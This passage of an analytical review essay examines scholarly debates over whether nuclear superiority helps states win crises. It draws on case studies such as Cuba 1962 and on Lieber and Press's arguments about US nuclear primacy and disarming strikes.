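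The political scientist Charles Glaser made a similar objection in a discussion of Kroenig's book (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25*). Glaser agreed that superiority helps a state that would suffer much less than its rival, though he considered this ordinary bargaining theory. Ten warheads do far more damage than one, so the ability to destroy most of a small North Korean force would strengthen the American position. But he thought that further differences were probably illusory once tens of warheads had exploded on major cities and transport hubs, and certainly once hundreds had. Kroenig had measured damage by the number of warheads that arrived, cities hit and people killed. Glaser replied that these measures left out the likely collapse of a society that had lost its energy systems, communications and ports, after which a larger attack could do little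 more damage.

The formula alone does not prove Glaser right. When the cost of war is far greater than the stake, doubling the cost roughly halves the acceptable risk, however terrible the war already is. A state facing a cost of 2,000 would accept about half as much risk as a state facing 1,000. Superiority loses its value in the model only when the two costs are nearly equal, such as 1,000 and 1,050. So the disagreement is largely about whether a few hundred more warheads would double a country's loss or add only a few percent to it. Glaser knew of no comprehensive public study that answered this.

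In his reply, Kroenig asked why the threshold should be at tens or hundreds of warheads. He argued that millions of people would survive such an attack and that officials have a duty to protect them. Glaser had written that the survivors might face lives of misery, but Kroenig said he would still prefer a chance to live. He also asked what risk leaders would accept beyond the threshold, since both superpowers had clearly accepted some. Glaser can answer that question more easily than Kroenig suggests, because in the model two states facing the same enormous losses still accept some risk, and their stakes determine which accepts more.

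Kroenig also pointed to what officials did. In 1979, when the Soviet Union had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, Harold Brown told Congress that it was important to target Soviet nuclear forces to limit damage to the United States and its allies. Brown evidently thought that the scale of a nuclear war still mattered. He may have been wrong, but a mistaken belief can still affect a crisis if leaders on both sides share it. Glaser also argued that leaders might find destruction on this scale so hard to grasp that neither side would feel it had an advantage.

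T. Negeen Pegahi, another reviewer, questioned how Kroenig compared losses. She imagined a war that would kill 34 million people in a country of one billion and 33 million in a country of 100 million. By number of deaths, the smaller country has the advantage, even though it would lose a third of its people and the larger one about 3 percent. Kroenig answered that a state's willingness to run risks depends on its own expected losses, and that the outcome depends on how willing each side is. In the model, *C* has to measure how bad the war would be for each state, and counts of warheads or deaths might rank the two states wrongly.

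Kroenig thought that mutual assured destruction (MAD) was too unusual to serve as the general model of deterrence. He noted that the United States protects more than thirty allies and has to be ready for a crisis over any of them, sometimes against a country with a small arsenal. Glaser accepted this reasoning for opponents with small arsenals. Kroenig then claimed that Glaser had also conceded that MAD did not hold with Russia, but this misreads Glaser. He counted one of Russia, China and North Korea, evidently Russia, as capable of assured destruction. In the footnote Kroenig cited, Glaser said only that Kroenig's own estimate of twelve destroyed American cities would fall short of the usual standard for assured destruction.

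Winning more crises would not necessarily make a state safer. Glaser cites the game theorist Robert Powell's argument that a less vulnerable United States might press harder in crises and so become more likely to suffer a nuclear attack. In the first example, a state that runs the highest risk it will accept has an expected loss from war of 9.5 if war would do 200 units of damage, and 9.1 if it would do 100. Halving the damage hardly reduces the expected loss, because the state takes almost twice the risk.

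### Why the superpowers kept competing

Kroenig argued that if the United States needed only a second-strike capability, a few dozen weapons on submarines or other survivable platforms would have been enough, yet the country kept thousands. Jervis attributed this to an illogical American strategy. The political scientist Brendan Green offered a different explanation in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), one of the books that *Just Like Yesterday?* reviews. Using declassified documents from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations, Green argued that leaders kept competing for advantage because they did not trust parity to last or to be seen as parity.

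Supporters of superiority had technical reasons to doubt that either superpower's deterrent would stay secure. How well nuclear weapons could survive an attack varied over time, by type and between the two superpowers. A silo that was safe against one decade's missiles might be vulnerable to the more accurate missiles of the next. An attack on the enemy's command system could also delay retaliation long enough for other weapons to destroy more of its forces, and defenses might cope with a partial, disorganized reply. Green argued only that neither side could assume its deterrent would stay secure, not that such an attack would be easy or appealing. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have since made a similar argument about today's arsenals.

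Appearances mattered because a secure arsenal reassures allies and discourages rivals only if they believe it is secure. Leaders might also care about small changes in the balance that a theorist of the nuclear revolution would dismiss. Green argued that visible American efforts to compete made promises to allies more credible, which reduced friction within alliances and discouraged allies from acting independently. Gavin went further, writing that few allies would have trusted American protection if Washington had accepted parity.

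Green also thought that competition could bring benefits outside crises. He called it "efficient competition" when a state generates military power in some area more effectively than its rival. This could discourage challenges, divert the rival's resources and even force it to change its wider strategy. In Green's account, American presidents pursued the same kind of advantage through arms control. They used SALT to limit the Soviet advantage in numbers while protecting the American lead in quality, and to resist domestic pressure to curb the competition.

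This explains why sensible leaders might have kept competing after both sides could retaliate, but it does not show that the competition made either side safer. A state that doubts parity will last has reason to build submarines that are harder to find, which protects its own deterrent. But competing efficiently can also mean getting better at finding the rival's submarines, which undermines the rival's deterrent and gives it the same doubts. Green was uneasy about where his argument led, but he concluded that some nuclear modernization made sense as long as the United States kept its ambitious commitments abroad.

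## Did the side with more nuclear weapons win past crises?

Kroenig argues that a state that would lose less in a nuclear war can hold out longer in a crisis. If so, states with larger arsenals should usually have won their crises with other nuclear powers, and in his count they did. But his count covers only 26 confrontations, and changing how a few debatable cases are judged is enough to put the result in doubt.

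### Counting winners

Kroenig took twenty crises between nuclear-armed states from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, a long-established dataset. They run from the Korean War to the standoff that followed the 2001 attack on India's parliament. Some crises included several pairs of opponents because he counted Britain and France separately from the United States. For each pair, he recorded who had more warheads and who won. He estimated how superiority changed the chance of victory, allowing for conventional strength, second-strike capability, the stakes and other factors. States with superiority won more often. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, reports that they were over ten times more likely than inferior states to achieve their basic goals.

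Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reanalyzed the data in *Survivability not Superiority* and pointed out that Kroenig's 52 cases are 26 pairs, each entered twice, once from each side. If the United States won a crisis against the Soviet Union, then the Soviet Union did not win it, so the second entry adds almost no information.

Kroenig had tried to allow for this by grouping the two entries for each pair, but a coding error left him with 17 groups instead of 26. In his published results, a link this strong would appear by chance about 3 times in 1,000 if superiority made no difference. Correcting the groups raised that figure to about 4 in 100, and a further correction for small samples raised it to 7 in 100. Political scientists usually want 5 in 100 or less. A result of 7 in 100 is still some evidence, so the corrections weaken Kroenig's finding but don't refute it.

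The outcomes coded for individual crises are a more serious problem for Kroenig's finding. He changed two of the outcomes recorded by the ICB. He turned the Sino-Soviet border clash of 1969 from a stalemate into a Soviet victory, and the Korean crisis of 1950 from a Soviet victory into a stalemate. Both changes favored his hypothesis, since the Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons than China in 1969 and far fewer than the United States in 1950. Higgins and colleagues also questioned whether some cases belonged in the data. France had no usable arsenal during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Kroenig counted Israel as a nuclear power in the Six-Day War, but in May 1967, just before the war, the director of the CIA told the National Security Council that there were no nuclear weapons in the area. In the Congo in 1964, the United States only helped with a Belgian rescue mission.

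Higgins and colleagues tested how much these judgments mattered by generating hundreds of versions of the dataset in which each disputed entry had some chance of taking the alternative value. If the ICB's original verdicts on Korea and the 1969 clash each had about an even chance of being right, the effect of superiority was no longer significant, even at a looser threshold of 10 in 100. When they included all their proposed changes, a 5 percent chance of each change was enough to make the effect insignificant at that threshold. The 5 percent figure is less damning than it sounds, because the result was already at 7 in 100, close to the threshold.

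A larger dataset might settle such disputes, but it would not necessarily separate the effect of nuclear superiority from that of conventional superiority. In Kroenig's data, the state with more warheads also had the stronger conventional forces in every pair except those for Angola and Afghanistan. No democracy in the data had the stronger conventional forces but the smaller nuclear arsenal. There are therefore almost no cases to compare that would show whether the winners won because of their warheads, their armies and navies, or something else about them.

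Higgins and colleagues found that second-strike capability predicted victory more reliably than superiority did. The link was statistically significant at the usual level in all but two versions of their analysis. Following Kroenig's own reasoning, they argued that a state that could lose its whole force to a first strike has much more to fear from escalation, so it gives way sooner. They agreed with Jervis about crises in which both sides can retaliate. But their finding comes from the same twenty crises, and they urged caution about drawing any strong conclusion from them.

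### Demands, and who starts the trouble

An article by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, published in the same journal issue as Kroenig's, seemed to contradict his. They examined about 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at getting what they demanded. They argued that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory, and that using them would have such serious consequences for the state that did so that the threat is hard to believe. According to Preble and Ruiz, Sechser and Fuhrmann later found that states with a nuclear monopoly over their opponents succeeded in 16 percent of attempts, compared with 33 percent for states without nuclear weapons.

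In a reply on the blog The Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) objected that these results implied weakness was an advantage. In 10 of 29 models in the article's online appendix, having nuclear weapons significantly reduced a challenger's chance of success. He found this so implausible that he thought scholars should stop using the dataset. One reader suggested that weak states make threats only when the odds are good, which would raise their success rate. Kroenig answered that the appendix had ruled this out. He had also joked about reversing the Greek historian Thucydides' line that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. Another reader pointed out that the Athenian threat in that story failed. The people of Melos refused to submit, and Athens had to conquer the island. A powerful state may fail at coercion because it demands more than its target will give up without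 a fight.

The two articles also address different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states with nuclear weapons to states without them, and most of the targets in their data had none. Kroenig compared nuclear powers with one another. The think tank CNAS (2014) noted that both articles could be right if nuclear threats are usually hard to believe but a larger arsenal still helps in a crisis between nuclear powers, where the danger of nuclear use is greater.

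The two studies also count success differently. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at demands that a target change its behavior. Kroenig counted a state as the winner if it achieved its main goals, even if it only wanted to preserve the status quo. A successful defense of the status quo therefore counts as a win in his data but not in theirs, so their success rates should be lower if compelling a change is harder than deterring one. Kroenig also treated a compromise or stalemate as no better than a defeat. When Higgins and colleagues gave those outcomes a middle score and restored the ICB's verdicts, nuclear superiority was again not statistically significant.

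Even if superiority helps a state win crises, the state might be no safer if it faces just as many. Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, tested whether nuclear powers are less likely to start a crisis with a rival that has a better arsenal. The balance should have a strong effect at this stage, because a government can compare the arsenals before it decides whether to start a crisis. Suh found no such effect, and the result held under several measures of the balance.

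This might also explain part of the disagreement about who wins. A state with fewer nuclear weapons that starts a crisis anyway probably cares a lot about the outcome, so the crises that happen may be the ones in which superiority helps least. Kroenig reported that his result held after he corrected for this. Preble and Ruiz cite research on very unequal nuclear opponents, which found that the larger arsenal either made no difference or was a disadvantage, because the weaker side was more determined when its survival was at stake.

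Sechser made a more sweeping argument, which Preble and Ruiz repeat. If both sides know the nuclear balance and it decides the outcome, the weaker side should concede before a crisis begins. If they do not know the balance, it cannot influence them. This argument goes too far, because two governments can know each other's arsenals quite well and still be wrong about how much the other cares, and a crisis can be how they find out. Superiority could then help one side without deciding the outcome in advance.

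Researchers do not agree on how to measure superiority either. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, repeated two prominent studies with new data and found that their results depended on the measure of superiority. He also found from Cold War archives and interviews that leaders judged the balance inconsistently and often with poor information. A warhead count may therefore not reflect the advantage a president thought he had.

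The American pursuit of nuclear superiority also doesn't prove that superiority works. *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (Debs 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the nuclear balance can matter militarily, but finds that greater capabilities clearly improve security only under narrow conditions. Debs has suggested that politicians pursued superiority partly because departing from the accepted policy looks incompetent when nobody can tell which nuclear policies work.

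### Different kinds of crisis

Looking for one average effect of nuclear superiority may be a mistake. In a 2019 article that Preble and Ruiz cite, the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argued that nuclear crises differ in two important ways: whether one side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first, and how well leaders can control escalation. Together, these differences give four kinds of crisis.

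| Reason to use nuclear weapons first | Leaders control escalation | Example | Does superiority help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | India and China at Doklam, 2017 | No |
| Yes | Yes | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 | Sometimes, if fighting nears the nuclear level |
| No | No | Cuba, 1962 | Not directly, though it may affect how much risk leaders accept |
| Yes | No | A possible war between the United States and North Korea | Yes |

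At Doklam, a disputed area in the Himalayas, hundreds of Indian and Chinese soldiers faced each other, but neither government seriously expected a nuclear attack, so a larger arsenal was of little use to either. In a crisis with the United States, North Korea might fear losing its small nuclear force within hours, and the United States might be tempted to destroy it. A dataset full of crises like Doklam would make superiority look irrelevant, while one with more crises of this more dangerous kind might make it look important.

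It is hard to decide which kind of crisis a case was. Brendan Green and Austin Long published a critical response, and the four scholars debated how to classify particular crises. How the Cuban missile crisis is classified, for example, depends on whether American leaders believed they could disarm the Soviet Union.

### Cuba, October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, about 90 miles from Florida. After American reconnaissance planes photographed the launch sites, Kennedy and a group of advisers, later called the ExComm, began meeting on October 16 to decide how to remove the missiles. On October 22 he announced a naval blockade of the island. Two days later American nuclear forces went to DEFCON 2, one step short of general war.

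The United States had an enormous lead. It could have launched between 1,000 and 2,000 nuclear warheads at the Soviet Union, mostly from more than 500 bombers and about 200 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had 160 long-range bombers and 38 intercontinental missiles, and most of its roughly 3,350 warheads could not reach the United States. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Kennedy in 1961 that some Soviet weapons would probably hit the country even if the United States attacked first.

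Kennedy does not seem to have been much reassured by the U.S. nuclear lead. Preble and Ruiz report that on the first day of the meetings he asked what difference the missiles in Cuba made, since the Soviets already had "enough to blow us up now anyway." After the crisis he told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me." He believed there were about two dozen, but later estimates suggest that only six to eight were operational.

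On October 26 Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles from Cuba if the United States ended the blockade and promised not to invade. The next day he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Jupiters were obsolete, and Washington had already considered removing them. Kennedy told his advisers that the exchange would look like "a very fair trade" to any rational person. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, warned that NATO allies would conclude that the United States was giving up Turkey's defense to protect itself.

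Kennedy made the trade secretly. He publicly accepted the first offer and sent his brother Robert to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove the Jupiters. On October 28 Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing the missiles. Kennedy did not even tell his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, who later became president believing that firmness alone had worked. Bundy admitted in 1988 that "we misled our colleagues, our countrymen, our successors, and our allies."

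The secret affects how scholars should score the crisis. The United States got the missiles out of Cuba, but the Soviet Union got a promise that Cuba would not be invaded and the removal of missiles aimed at Soviet territory. Khrushchev wrote in a note at the time that the operation had achieved its goal. His claim isn't convincing as a description of the whole crisis, since he had wanted to keep the missiles in Cuba, but the outcome was not the simple retreat that the public saw. Under Kroenig's scoring, anyone who called it a compromise would have to enter a zero for both sides.

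Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether the nuclear balance had mattered. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said later that American nuclear "preponderance was essential" and had made the Russians back off. Six others, including McNamara, Bundy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk, wrote in *Time* magazine in 1982 that the nuclear balance had not been a critical factor. Kroenig discounts their essay because they were Democrats arguing against Ronald Reagan's military buildup. Preble and Ruiz reply that he does not apply the same suspicion to Dillon, a Republican. The tapes Kennedy secretly made in October 1962, without most of the speakers' knowledge, are more useful than any of these recollections.

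The tapes are good evidence about Kennedy, but Kroenig's theory also concerns Khrushchev. If Khrushchev was more frightened than Kennedy because his country would suffer more, American superiority could have helped even though Kennedy took no comfort from it. Preble and Ruiz say little about this possibility. They cite the historian Campbell Craig's finding that in the last days both leaders offered more than the other had demanded, which suggests that both strongly feared war but doesn't show who feared it more.

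The United States also had a large conventional advantage around Cuba. Its navy could stop Soviet ships, its troops could easily reach the island, and Khrushchev had no practical way to defend it without risking a much larger war. He might therefore have withdrawn even if the two nuclear arsenals had been equal. Higgins and colleagues found the same problem in the data as a whole.

American superiority had also helped cause the crisis, because one purpose of the Soviet deployment was to reduce the American lead. That lead could not protect either country from accidents. On October 27 American ships dropped depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered his crew to use the torpedo. By the usual account, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, refused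 his consent. Preble and Ruiz think such episodes discredit the idea that superiority decides crises. The episodes fit Schelling's version of brinkmanship better, because he assumed that leaders would not fully control the risks they created. But neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew about the danger on B-59, so it could not have helped either of them bargain.

### The Ussuri River, the Middle East and Kargil

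On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed 31 people. Fighting spread along the border, and the Soviet Union began threatening a nuclear attack. In August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer in Washington, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviets destroyed China's nuclear facilities. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier. Chinese leaders took the threat more seriously after Richard Helms, the CIA director, said publicly that Moscow had been asking other governments the same question. On September 11 Premier Zhou Enlai met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at the Beijing airport and agreed to talks.

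Kroenig calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence. Preble and Ruiz answer that China conceded nothing of substance. The two countries did not fully settle the border until after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Chinese troops stayed on Zhenbao. Preble and Ruiz also conclude that the Soviets did not compel China to do anything it was not already inclined to do, but this contradicts their own account, which says that Beijing had resisted talks. The Soviet threats probably got China to negotiate and stopped the fighting. They also frightened Chinese leaders so badly that in October the leaders left the capital and put China's nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in the country's history, which made an accidental launch more likely.

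In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. As Israel gained the upper hand, Washington feared that the Soviet Union would intervene and put American forces on DEFCON 3. Kroenig counts this as an American success because the Soviets stayed out and Israel accepted a ceasefire. He thinks a nearly two-to-one lead in warheads and more accurate missiles helped. Preble and Ruiz doubt that the nuclear balance mattered much, since neither superpower wanted to fight the other over Egypt and Syria. Without knowing whether Moscow had decided to intervene, it is hard to say that the alert deterred it. American warheads also cannot explain why Israel agreed to stop, since Israel was an American ally and Washington had other ways to put pressure on it.

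The 1973 war is clearer evidence that nuclear weapons do not prevent every kind of attack. Egypt and Syria suspected that Israel had the bomb and attacked anyway. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, reportedly told an Israeli minister afterward that Israel's nuclear weapons were the reason his army had not advanced to the Sinai passes. If so, the weapons may have limited the war even though they did not prevent it.

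In 1999 Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied positions near Kargil. India pushed many of them back with infantry and air attacks, and Pakistan withdrew the rest under American pressure. Kroenig treats India as the superior nuclear power and cites statements by its defense minister and national security adviser that support his view. Preble and Ruiz note that many of the records are still secret, and that Kroenig trusts these officials but rejects similar recollections from members of the Kennedy administration.

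It is unclear whether India had a nuclear advantage. Higgins and colleagues cite American officials who thought at the time that Pakistan had turned more of its nuclear material into weapons than India had. India also did not act as if it was confident in a nuclear advantage. It kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line, although crossing would have helped militarily and staying back led to Indian deaths. Pakistan lost the positions because India had stronger conventional forces nearby.

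Preble and Ruiz argue from these cases that crises are unique events and cannot reveal general laws. That is a fair warning about a dataset of 26 pairs, but it also applies to their own conclusion, because it means the Cuban missile crisis cannot prove either that superiority wins crises or that it never helps.

### Leads that could not disarm

The stronger side could not count on destroying its rival's ability to retaliate in any of these crises. Kennedy expected some Soviet weapons to get through, and by 1973 both superpowers could retaliate on a huge scale. The Soviet Union came closest in 1969, when it might have destroyed much of China's small arsenal. Even then, some Soviet officers expected China to fight on with its enormous army. Nikolai Ogarkov, later chief of the Soviet general staff, argued that a few nuclear weapons would "hardly annihilate" a country of that size.

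The record is therefore a test of whether a larger arsenal helps a state bargain with a rival that can still strike back. Any such advantage was too small to show up reliably in 26 pairs, though a small one could easily go unnoticed in so few cases. A state with nuclear primacy could consider destroying its rival's nuclear weapons instead of bargaining under threat from them. Bell and Macdonald expect superiority to matter most in crises where one side might be tempted to do this, but there have been almost no such crises to study.

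## Did the United States regain the ability to disarm its nuclear rivals?

The political scientists Lieber and Press argued in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006) that the United States was about to regain the nuclear primacy it had lost in the early 1960s. They thought the country would probably soon be able to destroy Russia's or China's long-range nuclear forces with a first strike.

### The 2006 claim

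Lieber and Press pointed to changes in all three countries. The United States had put more accurate missiles on its submarines, moved more of those submarines to the Pacific and improved the guidance of its land-based missiles. It was also giving its most common submarine warhead a new fuse so it could explode at ground level, which is better for destroying silos.

Russia had 58 percent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. Its submarines made only about two patrols a year, down from 60 in 1990, so all nine were usually in port. Its mobile missiles rarely left their bases, though they are hard to find once they do. China had 18 intercontinental missiles at fixed sites. It kept their warheads in storage and their fuel tanks empty, and fueling the missiles took about two hours.

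*The End of MAD?* (2006) details Lieber and Press's model of an American attack on Russia, the harder of the two rivals to disarm. They assigned the most accurate American weapons to the hardest targets, and the fastest weapons to the Russian forces that could react most quickly. They used standard unclassified formulas to estimate what would survive. James Wirtz, one of the critics in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer et al., 2007), noted that the modeled attack used 2,890 nuclear weapons against 799 targets, or about 3.6 for each.

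The attack in the model came as a surprise. Russia's submarines were in port and its mobile missiles were in their garrisons, except for a few that American sensors had already located. Russian leaders had no time to launch anything before the first warheads arrived. Under these conditions, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than expected, if only 70 percent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder. Lieber and Press said that a real attack was unlikely and might fail, but that Russia could no longer count on being able to retaliate. They thought an attack on China could succeed even if Chinese forces were on alert.

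### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a rival has 100 missiles in silos, each with a single warhead, and one attacking warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo. If the attacker sends two warheads to each silo, both fail 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so each silo has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed. But the chance of destroying all 100 silos is only about 37 percent (0.99^100).

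| Warheads per silo | Chance of destroying each silo | Average number of surviving missiles | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

With two warheads per silo, the attacker destroys an average of 99 out of 100 missiles. It still has a 63 percent chance of leaving at least one missile and a 26 percent chance of leaving two or more.

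Such an attack looks more attractive the more likely war already seems. Suppose a president believes there is some chance that the rival is about to launch all 100 missiles, and that the rival would certainly fire any that survived an American strike. If the president wants to minimize the expected number of missiles fired at the United States, striking first is better once the chance of a launch is above 1 percent. If the president thinks losing one city would be as bad as losing a hundred, striking first is better only when that chance is above 63 percent. Glaser and Kroenig had much the same disagreement about how much a few more warheads matter. In peacetime, when the chance of an attack is close to zero, waiting is better by either measure.

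Missile defense makes the strike more attractive. A defense that stopped half the incoming warheads would help little against 100 missiles, since about 50 would get through. But after the two-warhead attack, the same defense would raise the chance that nothing reached the United States from 37 to 61 percent. Lieber and Press therefore thought that a modest American defense made most sense as an addition to a first strike.

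The table assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. Extra warheads can make up for unreliable ones, but not for a failure that affects the whole attack. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival detects the attack and launches in time, the chance of success cannot exceed 90 percent, however many warheads the attacker uses. Extra warheads also don't help against a missile whose location is unknown. If the rival has nine mobile missiles in the countryside and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all nine is only 63 percent.

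### Objections to the scenario

The most damaging criticisms concerned warning and hidden missiles, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces at Stanford University, also disputed how badly those forces had decayed. In *Open to question* (2006), he pointed out that the United States had cut its own intercontinental missiles by half and its strategic bombers by two-thirds since the Cold War, and that Russia's new Topol-M missile had failed only one of its 15 flight tests. Lieber and Press answered on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), that a smaller but more accurate American force now had far fewer targets to hit. Their answer is convincing, because the success of a disarming strike depends on how many weapons are available for each target and how well they work.

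Podvig's objection about Russia's mobile missiles was stronger. He wrote that outsiders knew very little about how often the missiles went on patrol, and that it was a stretch to assume they never did. Lieber and Press replied that they had meant only that at times none was on patrol, and that a few experts had told them so. Blair and Chen (2006), in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, reported hearing from experts with access to intelligence that at least one regiment was normally in the field and often two, which would mean nine to 18 missiles. They estimated that between a handful and tens of Russian mobile weapons would survive.

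They also doubted that the United States could prepare in secret. It kept its bombers unarmed in peacetime, and by their estimate, the first would need at least 12 hours to get ready and most of the force about three days. Crews would have to load weapons and move tanker aircraft while Russian intelligence was watching. The model assumed that Russia would notice none of this, even though a crisis would have given Russia strong reason to look.

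The dispute over Russia's radars mattered less than it seemed. Lieber and Press had said that submarines in the Pacific could fire through a gap in Russian radar coverage, and that Russian leaders might not learn of the attack until the warheads exploded. Podvig calculated that a radar near Moscow would detect a missile fired from the Pacific at one of Russia's main missile bases about 12 minutes before impact. Russia would get about as much warning of a launch off Norway, and it had never had much more. Blair and Chen agreed that Russia probably could not launch in time, but they put the American margin at a few minutes at most and possibly only seconds, too little for a cautious planner to rely on.

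Wirtz objected more broadly that the United States might be able to disarm Russia in peacetime but would have no reason to try. By the time a crisis might give it a reason, Russia would have sent submarines to sea and dispersed its mobile missiles. Lieber and Press conceded that an attack without warning was very unlikely, but replied that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to surprise attack and that dispersing missiles could look like preparation for a launch. Blair and Chen thought that dispersal, once complete, would make a crisis safer because Russia could retaliate again. If both pairs are right, the danger is greatest while the missiles are leaving their bases, when the United States could see that it was losing its chance to disarm Russia.

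Even a few surviving weapons might deter an attack. Tom Sauer, another critic in Lantis and colleagues, argued that one would be enough if it were accurate and invulnerable, since he could hardly imagine an American interest worth the loss of a major city. Lieber and Press replied that leaders had taken far greater risks in both world wars, and that American officials in the 1950s had planned to attack the Soviet Union without being certain of escaping retaliation. The world wars are weak evidence that leaders would knowingly take such a risk, because few of those who entered them expected such losses. The plans of the 1950s are better evidence, though the United States never had to carry them out.

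### Did Washington want primacy?

The Pentagon replied to the article in *Foreign Affairs*, which had published it. Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, began by saying that it contained "so many errors" that the department had to correct the record (Flory, Payne and colleagues' *Nuclear Exchange*, 2006). As Blair and Chen summarize the exchange, Flory said that American forces existed to retaliate, and that deep cuts in the arsenal were inconsistent with a first-strike strategy. Keith Payne, Gray's co-author on *Victory is Possible*, argued that by the mid-1960s the United States had given up trying to win a nuclear war. He added that it had since retired its best silo-destroying missile, the Peacekeeper, and had almost no defenses against a Russian attack.

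Lieber and Press answered that the remaining weapons had become better at destroying silos than retaliation required, and that declassified plans from as late as 1969 included preemptive attacks. Podvig thought Lieber and Press had the stronger argument, although he wrote on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that primacy was "most certainly not" a deliberate American policy. He added that an unintended capability was no less dangerous. Sauer blamed the capability on the nuclear laboratories and midlevel officials, who had resisted cuts after the Cold War. Whether the United States had intended it would matter to Russian planners mainly if the answer helped them predict what the country would build next.

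In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press revised this part of their argument and said that the United States was intentionally seeking "strategic primacy", an ability to defeat enemy nuclear forces. The tools for this included missile defense, submarine hunting, cyberattacks and conventional missiles as well as nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press reported that officials who worked on regional war plans typically found this goal uncontroversial, because these officials expected that the United States might have to fight a country such as North Korea.

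Jeffrey Lantis doubted that nuclear primacy brought any political benefit, since American superiority had not stopped China's military modernization or the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea. Lieber and Press replied that superiority should help most when vital American interests were at stake, and pointed to the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Cuba is a poor example, because Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement.

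### Accuracy and sensors

The debate then moved from Russia's decline to technology. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by Austin Long and Brendan Green, used evidence from the Cold War and after to argue that American intelligence had been much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts believed. If they were right, some forces that theorists had treated as secure were at risk even when mutual assured destruction seemed firmly established.

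In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center summary of their research, Lieber and Press estimated that an American submarine warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance three decades later. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying one silo, an attacker would need 49 warheads at the 1985 odds and two at the later odds.

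Sending dozens of warheads to one silo would not have worked, because the explosion of one that missed could destroy or deflect those behind it. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that greater accuracy removes most of this problem. A modern warhead should hit if it arrives, so a second one can follow in case the first fails on the way. Accuracy also allows smaller explosions high enough above the ground to produce little fallout. Wirtz had thought that the 2006 attack would kill or injure about 25 million Russians. A president might find it easier to consider an attack that killed far fewer people.

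The evidence that the United States could destroy hidden weapons is weaker. Lieber and Press noted that the United States had at times during the Cold War trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, and that satellites, drones and ground sensors had improved greatly since. AI may improve these tools further. Ludvik pointed out that, because of secrecy, Lieber and Press had to rely on old data about submarines, which cannot show how vulnerable today's are. Their analysis of mobile missiles covered North Korea's road network, and they acknowledged in a footnote that the results did not apply directly to countries as large as Russia or China. Ludvik added that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it had ended in a disarming strike.

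An ability to destroy most of a rival's weapons might still not be worth having. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter advised the United States not to pursue damage limitation against China. They thought the benefits would be small because China could probably preserve its ability to retaliate, while the attempt would damage relations and increase the pressure on both countries to escalate early in a crisis.

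Lieber and Press thought restraint would achieve little, because the sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces are also essential for conventional war. The United States would keep improving them whatever it decided about nuclear strategy, and its rivals would respond. This is a good reason to expect some competition, but it applies to some programs more than others. The United States needs satellites and precision missiles to fight a modern war, but it could fight one without trailing Chinese missile submarines or building a national missile defense.

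### What fear of primacy may have caused

In 2006, Lieber and Press warned that Russia and China might respond to their vulnerability by building more weapons, keeping them on higher alert and adopting hair-trigger policies for using them. On Podvig's website, Press guessed that Russia would actually respond with restraint and China much more vigorously. China, unlike Russia, could plausibly go to war with the United States, most likely over Taiwan.

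Blair and Chen thought such warnings had proved wrong. Russia's forces had been about that vulnerable since the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and China's had been for decades. Neither country had started an arms race or become readier to strike first. China had kept a small arsenal and a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, because its leaders believed that the threat of even limited retaliation would prevent nuclear blackmail.

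The argument was strong in 2006, but China's buildup of warheads and missile silos has since weakened it. The Pentagon has reported that China is also building early-warning systems and moving part of its force toward launching on warning, a danger raised in the 2006 article.

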